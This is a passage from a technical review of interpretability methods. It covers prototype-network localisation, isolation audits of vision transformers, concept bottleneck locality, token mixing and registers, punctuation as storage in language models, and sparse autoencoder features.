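Their alternative, PixPNet, computes each cell's exact receptive field and displays it as the box. It cuts the backbone off at an earlier layer to keep the fields small. In its heat map, each pixel takes the highest similarity among the cells whose receptive fields contain it. To compare this map with the stretched one, Carmichael and colleagues started from a random image and put the real pixels back in the order each map ranks them. They recorded the share of pixels needed to restore the prototype's original similarity.

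| Backbone (last layer kept) | Mean receptive field | Accuracy on CUB | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, stretched map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (fourth pooling layer) | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16 (fourth pooling layer) | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16 (fifth pooling layer) | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19 (fifth pooling layer) | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

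The new map is clearly better, but it also shows a trade-off between localisation and accuracy. Accuracy rises with the size of the receptive field, reaching 81.8% when the field is the whole image. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. That is plausible for the two versions with small fields, which lose about five or six points of accuracy. It is much less plausible when a box covers half of the image, because that area is too large to isolate a part such as a bird's head.

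### Changing the pixels outside the box

Some of the pixels in a cell's receptive field may have almost no effect on it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure the effect directly. Let s(x) be a prototype's similarity map for an image x. Its spatial misalignment is

Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

where x̄ ranges over all images that match x inside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the explanation. Sacha and colleagues define the region by the top 10% of pixels instead of the top 5%, which makes the test slightly more lenient.

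Searching all such images is impossible, so the benchmark looks for a bad one. It takes the most active prototype and changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, using the gradient to lower the prototype's similarity. It then measures how far the box moves, as 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' intersection to their union. It also records the percentage drop in the prototype's highest similarity and its change in rank, which is how many more prototypes of other classes now exceed it.

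The same work proposes a training fix in which the network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's region blacked out. A penalty applies if the two similarity maps differ. This lengthens training by about 40%. An addition that takes less computation hides random rectangles in the training images. The table compares ProtoPNet and three of its descendants on CUB, each with its best version of the fix. For TesNet, the best version uses only the random rectangles.

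| Network | Training | Box movement | Loss of similarity | Change in rank | Accuracy before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Standard | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| | Fixed | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | Standard | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| | Fixed | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Standard | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
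| | Fixed | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Standard | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| | Fixed | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

The fix works well for ProtoPNet and barely at all for ProtoPool. It doesn't shrink the receptive field, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The size of the field seems to matter. When Sacha and colleagues replaced the standard ProtoPNet's ResNet-34 backbone with a VGG16, the loss of similarity fell from 23.7% to 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG's narrower field. ProtoTree, which passes its similarities through a decision tree, shows why one metric isn't enough. Its top prototype lost only 6.5% of its similarity, but the network lost 12 points of accuracy.

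### Patches that only look alike

Even a correctly placed box does not explain why the network treats two patches as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained ProtoPNets on CUB and added imperceptible noise to only the patches being compared. In one example, the network had matched a head prototype to a bird's head. After the noise was added, it matched the prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach and still identified the species correctly.

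They then ran the attack on 200 correctly classified images and counted it as successful if any of the five most active prototypes moved to a different place. It succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on perturbed images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

In their other experiment, which needs no attacker, they saved the images of half of the species as low-quality JPEGs before training, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. The resulting networks classified 80–82% of test images correctly when the same species were compressed in the test set, but only 45–50% when no test images were compressed. The similarities to the top prototypes also fell sharply without compression, although the pictures look almost the same to a person. The networks had evidently learned to use compression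 artefacts, but their explanations still paired one ordinary-looking patch of bird with another. Compressing random training images raised accuracy on uncompressed images to 76–78% and made the similarities steadier, but did not fully solve the problem.

These failures concern what a match means more than where it is. A JPEG artefact, like the blurred backgrounds in the shortcut experiments, can lie inside the highlighted region without the user realising that the match depends on it.

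### Encoding each part alone

Attacks show what could change a prototype's score, which may not be what normally produces it. Vision transformers allow a more direct test, because one can delete everything outside a region from the token sequence. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) calls this an isolation audit. For each region that a method uses in its explanation, the audit keeps only that region's patch tokens, the class token (which collects information for the final decision) and any register tokens (which belong to no patch). These tokens alone pass through every block, and the method then computes its class scores by its usual rule.

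They also measure leakage in pixels. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a method credits to region n of image x. Let xₙ be the image with every region except n removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only n removed. Removal means replacing the pixels with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise. Then

conflation = Σₙ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |eₙ(x)|

Suppose a method assigns 10 units of evidence to a bird's head. If greying out everything except the head lowers that score from 10 to 6, conflation is 40%. If greying out only the head lowers it from 10 to 9, retained evidence is 90%. Both percentages should be low if the evidence comes from the head.

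The table gives results on CUB. The accuracies cover the whole test set, and the last two columns cover 200 test images with the mean colour as the replacement. "Retrained" means Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last blocks and the classifier on isolated regions. ProtoPNet uses a transformer backbone here.

| Method | Original accuracy | Isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
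|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

Isolation lowers accuracy by 33 points for both PDiscoFormer and Zhu and colleagues' method, 40 for ProtoPNet, 48 for ProtoPFormer and 82 for ProtoViT, leaving ProtoViT near the chance level of 0.5%. SOP, which already encodes its groups of features separately, loses only 5 points.

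Some of this loss may come from unfamiliar inputs, since most of these networks had trained only on whole images. The methods kept their accuracy to within about a point when Tomczyk and colleagues encoded the entire image as one region, so deleting tokens is not harmful in itself. But cutting the image into five compact chunks unrelated to the model's own regions also reduced the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' method to 64.3%. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against reading the loss as the share of the decision that leaks.

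The retrained figures are a better measure of whether the regions contain enough evidence. After isolated retraining, PDiscoFormer recovers to within 4 points of its original accuracy on CUB, and on a dataset of car models it exceeds its original accuracy (88.1% against 85.6%). Its parts apparently contain most of the information the task requires, although the original network also used the rest of the image. ProtoViT recovers very little. Its regions cover only 16% of the image on average, and even with larger parts from another model it reaches only 44.8%.

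In the examples that Tomczyk and colleagues illustrate, existing methods still assign a part 75–95% of its evidence after its pixels are made a uniform colour. The averages in the table are somewhat lower, at 66–86% for every method except SOP. A score with a large constant component would also survive this removal, so the results don't quite establish Tomczyk and colleagues' conclusion that the remaining evidence must come from elsewhere in the image. ProtoViT could be such a case, since its scores change little whether the region or everything else is removed.

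Low conflation is easy to achieve with large regions. A single region that covers the whole image has a conflation of zero, because there is nothing else to remove. SOP benefits from a similar effect because its feature groups overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups leaves most of the pixels in place.

A larger backbone can make the problem worse. With a transformer of about 1.1 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues' method classified 9.3% of 300 test images correctly from the foreground patches alone and 90.0% from the background patches alone. With the smaller backbone, the figures were 88.3% and 2.7%. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger network stores its evidence about the species in background tokens, and that attention passes it to the foreground tokens. However, the method itself determines which patches count as background, so these figures alone do not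 establish that the evidence lies outside the bird.

### A classifier built from isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, computes each piece of evidence only from the pixels that receive the credit. It separates the object from the background, divides it into six parts without labelled examples of parts, and encodes each part alone. It also encodes each of the 15 pairs of parts to capture evidence that neither part contains by itself. The score for a species is the exact sum of the part and pair terms, each of which measures how closely a part or pair matches that species' prototype.

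On CUB it reaches 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention and 92.1% for a plain classifier with the same backbone. Conflation is zero by design. Retained evidence is 5.9%, which comes from the replacement pixels, while the full-attention version retains 86.0% with identical parts and prototypes. This is the clearest evidence that attention causes the leakage, since little else differs between the two. The evidence credited to a part also predicts the effect of removing that part's tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods.

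Preventing the two parts of a pair from attending to each other left accuracy on CUB unchanged at 91.8%, so the pair terms depend on the combined appearance of the two parts.

The guarantee covers only the classification, once the division into parts is fixed. The step that finds the parts uses the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background with that of another photograph and kept the division fixed, none of the predictions changed. When they let the system find the object and its parts again, 21.5% of them changed, slightly more than for the full-attention version. Recomputing the parts after each removal also lowered the correlation between claimed and actual effects from 0.93 to 0.62, this time with the effects measured by replacing pixels. The shape of the parts doesn't appear to reveal the species, though. With every part painted a uniform colour, the part terms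 classified 0.7% of images correctly, which is about chance.

Isolation also lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on a dataset of aircraft, and the complete system needs 3.5 times the computation of a plain classifier, mostly to find the parts. Dividing a bird into twelve parts instead of three lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 90.9%.

It is not yet clear that people benefit. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people chose the correct species from four candidate explanations 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 40.4% with Grad-CAM heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they judged whether the model's prediction was right, they did better with Grad-CAM (64.6% against 53.4%, where 50% is guessing).

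### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts in place of learned patches. A concept predictor scores the image for concepts such as "red fruit" or "has bowl", and a label predictor, often a single linear layer, computes the class from those scores alone. A user can then trace a wrong label to a wrong concept score, provided the score for "red fruit" depends on the pixels that show the red fruit.

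In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region in an image as a minimal set of pixels sufficient to fully predict the concept. A model respects locality if its concept score uses only those pixels. The region need not be unique, since in a picture of two apples, either apple is enough to establish "has apple".

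This standard differs from the one for prototype networks because Raman and colleagues define the region by where the concept is, whereas Sacha and colleagues define it by the model's own similarity map. A model that recognised red fruit by the bowl beneath it, and highlighted the bowl, would be aligned with its own explanation but would still violate locality by Raman and colleagues' standard.

Raman and colleagues measure how far a concept's score, which lies between 0 and 1, can move in three situations:

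- **Leakage:** the largest change that any alteration outside the local region can produce, averaged over concepts. This is close to Δ for prototypes, but with the true region held fixed.
- **Intervention:** the largest difference in score between the image and any other image in the dataset with the same true value for the concept.
- **Masking:** the change after covering the region of an unrelated concept, which should be small, and after covering the concept's own region, which should be large.

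The leakage metric allows unrealistic images, so the intervention metric uses only real ones. But two real images that both contain red fruit can also differ in the fruit itself, so a large intervention value doesn't prove that the model used the background. Masking is easier to interpret, but someone has to mark each concept's region.

Raman and colleagues find that many concept-based models used in practice violate locality, even on datasets without shortcuts. They attribute this to predictors that cannot always distinguish between concepts. Their findings on leakage were similar, up to a point, when they limited the size of the alterations. They leave aside global concepts, for which the local region is the whole image, so every model passes automatically. These would include overall brightness and arguably the absence of an object, which can be confirmed only by checking the whole image.

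Newer models are designed to enforce locality. Tomczyk and colleagues mention a bottleneck model that ties each concept to the attention map of a single object part, and another approach that encodes parts in separate streams before predicting their attributes. Their audit gives a reason to prefer separate streams. Restricting a concept predictor to one region of the last layer does not help much if the tokens there already carry information from the rest of the image.

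## Whether a token's activation describes that token

The leakage between tokens that undermined part-based classifiers affects any method that treats the vector at position j as a description of input j. An attention map colours an image patch by how much attention its token receives, and a token heat map colours a word by a score computed from the vector at that word's position. A researcher who trains a probe on the vectors at adjectives usually takes the result to be about the adjectives.

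These readings assume both that the vector at position j is mainly about input j and that information about input j is mainly at position j. Either assumption can fail without the other. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists many earlier papers that relied on such assumptions without justifying them. Some of these papers summed the attention to one position over several layers, even though that position may hold a different mixture of words in each layer.

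### How attention mixes tokens

Before the first layer, the vector at each position encodes only that token and its position. Attention then mixes vectors across positions. Suppose a text consists of the two tokens "not" and "good", and a model has two layers. In each layer, the new vector at "not" is 90% its previous vector and 10% the vector at "good", and the new vector at "good" is 60% its previous vector and 40% the vector at "not".

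The second layer mixes vectors that are already mixtures, so the share of "not" at the position of "good" becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

| Position | After layer 1: "not", "good" | After layer 2: "not", "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 90%, 10% | 85%, 15% |
| "good" | 40%, 60% | 60%, 40% |

The final vector at "good" is 60% "not", even though the position kept most of its own vector in both layers. Someone who read the second layer's weights as attention between words would wrongly conclude that the vector is 60% "good".

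Real layers are harder to track because an attention head multiplies each vector by a learned matrix before adding it, so a large weight can transfer very little. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found that translation models attend to the end marker or final full stop of the source sentence when they are drawing mainly on the translation so far. A high weight on the full stop then means that the model is taking little from the source sentence.

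Different attention weights can give the same output. In BERT, a language model in which every position can attend to every other, each attention head adds up 64-dimensional vectors. Brunner and colleagues proved that once a text is slightly longer than 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. When they subtracted the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, a peak of attention to separator tokens in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

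### Background patches that describe the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports an extreme case of mixing in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. Its attention maps had bright spots on plain background, where the output vectors had a norm (length) roughly ten times that of the others. In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens exceeded 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

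They trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. The probes in the first two rows below test for information about the patch itself, and the others for information about the whole image.

| Test | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's own pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
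| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A classifier can identify a car from the token of a blank background patch almost as well as from the class token, but that background token contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to store information about the whole image in the tokens of redundant patches.

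The ImageNet row suggests that ordinary tokens also carry information from other patches. A single ordinary token is enough to identify an image's category, out of 1,000, in 65.8% of cases, though a square of 14 × 14 pixels would rarely be enough by itself. This mixing seems to happen at every patch, with the high-norm tokens as the extreme case.

They fixed this by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence and discarding them at the output. The high norms then disappeared from the patch tokens of DINOv2 and two other kinds of vision transformer, and a single register was enough to remove the visible spots. On one dataset, the score of a method that finds objects from patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Some later models also use registers for other purposes.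 *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model for sequences of images that exchanges information between frames through registers and keeps them for later tasks.

### Where the output comes from when the map is clean

Registers make attention maps look better, but the maps may still not show what the output depends on. In the last attention layer of a model with registers, the class token receives

o = Σ aᵢvᵢ (over patches) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (over registers)

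where a is an attention weight and v is the vector that the head reads from that token. The usual heat map shows only the patch weights. It is a good guide to the output only if the first sum dominates.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this by setting the attention to either the patches or the registers to zero. They compared the result with the normal output using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same images close together. In the small and base versions of DINOv2, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the large and giant versions they did not, and in the giant version the registers alone came closer than the patches alone. In both larger versions, classifiers trained on the normal output also did poorly when given the output from the patches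 alone.

In one example from the giant model, the attention map was clean, but the cosine similarity between the patch-based output and the full output was −0.0092, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Lappe and Giese note that not every image is this extreme. Any information the registers hold about the image must have come from patches in earlier layers, but the last layer's map can't show which ones.

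Leaving out the registers doesn't solve the problem. In the giant model without them, the class token's final state comes mostly from its own state one layer earlier. That earlier state reaches the output through the residual connection, so it never appears in the attention map.

High-norm tokens are almost identical across images, and an earlier study concluded from this that they hold nothing specific to the image. Lappe and Giese found the same similarity in the giant model's highest-norm register (average cosine 0.9989), but a few huge coordinates produce that figure, and the model scales them down before the attention layer processes the token. The smaller coordinates can still differ from image to image, which would explain why Darcet's probes succeeded.

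The background also still influences patch similarity maps. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by its similarity to the class token, then counted how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the labelled object. It did in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a ResNet. Covering the highest-scoring half of the image did not reduce the transformer's accuracy, but covering the lowest-scoring 70% reduced it sharply.

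A user who took the highest-scoring patches as the evidence for a classification would therefore cite pixels the model can do without. The tokens at those positions may still matter, because the model recomputes every vector after the masking and may gather the same information elsewhere. Limiting attention to nearby patches in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the share of top patches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Prototype networks with small receptive fields face a similar trade-off.

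### Keeping global information out of patches

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied how global information enters background patches. In the large DINOv2 model, they tracked background patches that eventually received more attention from the class token than any part of the object did. These patches began to attend heavily to the class token around layer 13 and gave it 40% of their attention at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

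The order of events is only suggestive evidence of a cause, so Ma and colleagues also capped how much attention any patch could give the class token.

| Cap on attention to the class token | Norm of the affected patches | Norm of ordinary background | Class token's attention to the affected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
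| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that reading from the class token contributes to the problem. It is probably not the whole cause, since the affected patches still had more than twice the norm of ordinary background patches when that reading was completely blocked.

Closing the route in an already trained model also improves its patch features. On one test of labelling image regions from text, OpenCLIP's score rose from 33.4 to 40.5 with no change to the weights, and to 45.1 after fine-tuning that discouraged unusually high attention to the class token. In the giant DINOv2 model, the overlap between the attention map and the object rose from 47% to 60%. Also removing directions associated with the class token from what patches pass on raised the overlap to 68%, compared with 61% for a model trained with registers.

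These tests measure how well the maps match objects, but a map can match an object perfectly and still misrepresent the output, as happened with the giant model with registers. The separation is also only partial, because information can still pass between patches. Ma and colleagues leave it to future work to train a model from scratch with this restriction.

### How much of a word stays at its position

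Text has no equivalent of a blank background patch, but mixing is just as common. Brunner and colleagues measured it with hidden token attribution. Let eⱼ be the vector at position j in some layer, and xᵢ the input vector of token i. The contribution of token i to position j is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Token i's share of the vector at position j is how strongly a small change in token i would alter that vector, divided by the total for all tokens. The paper computes this share for a twelve-layer BERT on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

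| Layer | Median contribution of a position's own token | Positions where another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally to a vector, each would account for 1.7% of it. Even in the last layer, a position's own token typically contributes about six times that much, and most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. But in 30% of cases, a heat map that assigned the final vector to the token at its position would show the wrong token as the main influence.

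The percentages measure sensitivity and don't divide the vector into parts. The denominator also adds up the sizes of many effects that may partly cancel.

Ferrando and colleagues got higher figures with a different measure. They estimated each position's contribution within a layer from how close its transformed vector lies to the layer's output, then multiplied the layers together as in the "not good" example. By the end of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, a token contributed 41% of the vector at its own position in a German–English translation model and more than 47% in a multilingual model. The measure, the models and the task all differ from those in the BERT study, so it is hard to tell which explains the gap. Even on the higher estimates, more than half of the final vector comes from other tokens.

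### Storage at punctuation

Mixing matters most when a model moves information to an unexpected place. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave the language model Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both characters are invited to a gala, and each story ends with a phrase such as "John feels very". The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous", then replaced activations with those from a story in which the feelings were reversed.

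| Activations replaced | Change in the preference |
|---|---|
| The phrases about parties, with their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without their commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The two commas therefore had about as much effect as all the words before them, including "loves" and "hates". The experiment held the attention weights fixed, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the commas. The figures measure how much the commas contribute under the model's normal pattern of attention, not how well the model could perform without them.

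Dependence on punctuation also grew with distance. When the phrases ended in full stops and the question followed directly, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15.

The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction that represents sentiment from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions from every token had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Examining only the emotional words would therefore miss nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy.

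In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token's vectors. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the language model to reproduce the earlier text from it. They scored recovery by the negative log probability of the true text, where lower is better. Across the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best recovery, and nouns were among the worst.

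They also deleted punctuation or common function words from test questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without function words. On a test with long distracting passages, it fell from 38.8% to 35.9% and 33.1%, respectively. This is weaker evidence of storage, because deleting words also makes a text unnatural and sometimes ambiguous. Accuracy still fell on both tests when GPT-4o deleted only words it labelled safe to remove, but those labels may not be right for another model.

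The vector at a full stop can encode much of the sentence before it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reproduce a sentence from the vector of the full stop after it, in seven language models. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were perfect at every layer tested. For sentences with more varied grammar, they usually reproduced more than half word for word.

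Recovery alone does not make punctuation special, though. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token of a standard language model. They argue that the vector is a smooth function of the model's weights, so two prompts can share a vector only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and ordinary training never lands exactly on that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

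In a causal language model, each token has access only to the text before it, so every token, whether a comma or a noun, is the last token of some shorter prompt. In principle, its final vector identifies the entire preceding text. Reconstruction tests can therefore show only how easily a decoder extracts that text.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether three models depend on punctuation. They had fine-tuned the models on small logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the vectors of the full stops and question mark to zero to test whether those vectors were necessary and, separately, set all the other vectors to zero to test whether the punctuation vectors were sufficient.

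| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | None |

In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone passed both tests. But it is also the last token of the prompt, where a language model normally produces its answer, so any token in that position might have passed. In the first five layers, the full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient.

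A more specific test gives better evidence that models store information at full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at a prompt's first full stop with one from another prompt, then asked the model about the other prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the other prompt about 60% of the time when they made the swap at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The match rate also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had hardly any effect in Gemma. Some models therefore do store information at punctuation, but an auditor can't assume that a new model does, or that the information stays there through every layer.

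### What decodable identity supports

Mixing matters less when a vector still clearly identifies its own token, as most do. Brunner and colleagues matched 93% of the vectors in BERT's last layer to the right token by applying a learned linear map and then finding the nearest input vector in the same passage.

This supports the claim that position j contains the identity of token j. It doesn't show that the vector is mainly about that token, since another token was the largest contributor 30% of the time in the same layer. It also doesn't show that information about the token stays at that position, and the commas in the party stories are a counterexample.

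McCoy and colleagues provide some evidence that the model also uses the identity stored there. They approximated the vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as sums of terms that each pair a word with a grammatical or logical role. They then edited the model's internal representation of its input by subtracting one term and adding another. For example, they edited the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that the model responded as if the economists were polite. When they edited every position that should change according to their analysis, the edits succeeded 90% of the time on average across 31 types of edit.

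They then repeated the edits at the target token's position alone. Swapping one word for another generally worked almost as well as before, but changing a word's role worked much less often, apparently because other positions still held the original structure. In this model, the locality claim holds fairly well for which word is present but poorly for how words relate. A researcher who changed the role of "polite" only at its own position might see little effect and wrongly conclude that the model does not use information about what the adjective describes.

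## Sparse autoencoder features as single directions

The vector at one token position represents many concepts, and polysemantic neurons rarely separate them. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions that do. People who interpret SAE features usually still make a locality assumption, but about directions instead of neurons. They assume that each concept has its own direction in one layer's activations, and that this direction means the same thing whatever other concepts are present.

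### How an SAE rewrites an activation

A researcher trains an SAE on activations from a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Let x be one activation with n coordinates. The SAE has m latents, often 16 to 64 times as many as x has coordinates. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

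The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b and applies a function f, such as a ReLU, that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the sparse code z, a list of m activations of which only a few are above zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions dⱼ, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus an offset c. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

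The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, the penalty favors few and small activations, and λ sets the balance between them. Some designs limit the active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the highest encoder scores, BatchTopK applies such a limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

In the earlier example of three concepts on a flat disc, an SAE could use the three arrows as both its encoder and decoder directions.

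Training doesn't label latents, so researchers label them using the inputs that activate them most. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 such passages for each latent and had a language model write a short description. A second model received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones activated it. They used this model's accuracy as the latent's interpretability score.

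A convincing label is weak evidence by itself. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences that most strongly activated different directions in BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% for random directions, and 14% of sets chosen at random.

The restriction to one layer and one token is a design choice. Crosscoders share latents between layers, and other variants extend latents across tokens. The remaining assumptions are harder to remove: that a concept needs only one direction, that a latent is a basic unit, that latents work independently of each other, and that the dictionary covers what matters.

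### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts (as might be possible for latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (as with breeds of dog), and irreducible otherwise.

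Days of the week are a natural candidate for a feature that needs more than one direction. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A model with only this number couldn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so it couldn't work out which day comes two days later. With both coordinates, it could add two days by rotating the point around the circle.

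To find features that a single direction cannot represent, Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder directions of SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in order. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

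They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the position of the starting day, they fitted a linear map from the activations' five main directions of variation to a point on the unit circle. They replaced one day's point with another's, such as Monday's with Friday's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's entire activation at that position with the one from a Friday prompt. The plane they found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's logit minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where a lower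 number means a stronger preference for the new answer.

The circle is therefore sufficient for these tasks when the rest of the activation is set to its average. The experiment doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because replacing the rest also removed any backup copy of the day. A clear circle alone is poor evidence that a model uses it, since GPT-2 has equally clear circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly.

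A rival account starts from one-dimensional concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) generates artificial "months" as separate on/off features that tend to occur together when they are close in the calendar. Shi and colleagues explain that compressing twelve such features produces a similar circle. It is therefore unclear how many dimensions the underlying concept has, but reading latents one at a time is a problem on either account, because the direction for January depends on those for December and February.

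### Shapes that use up latents

A feature manifold is a continuous shape, such as a circle. An SAE can represent a circle with two latents per axis (one for each sign) or with many latents that are each active on a short arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into finer arcs.

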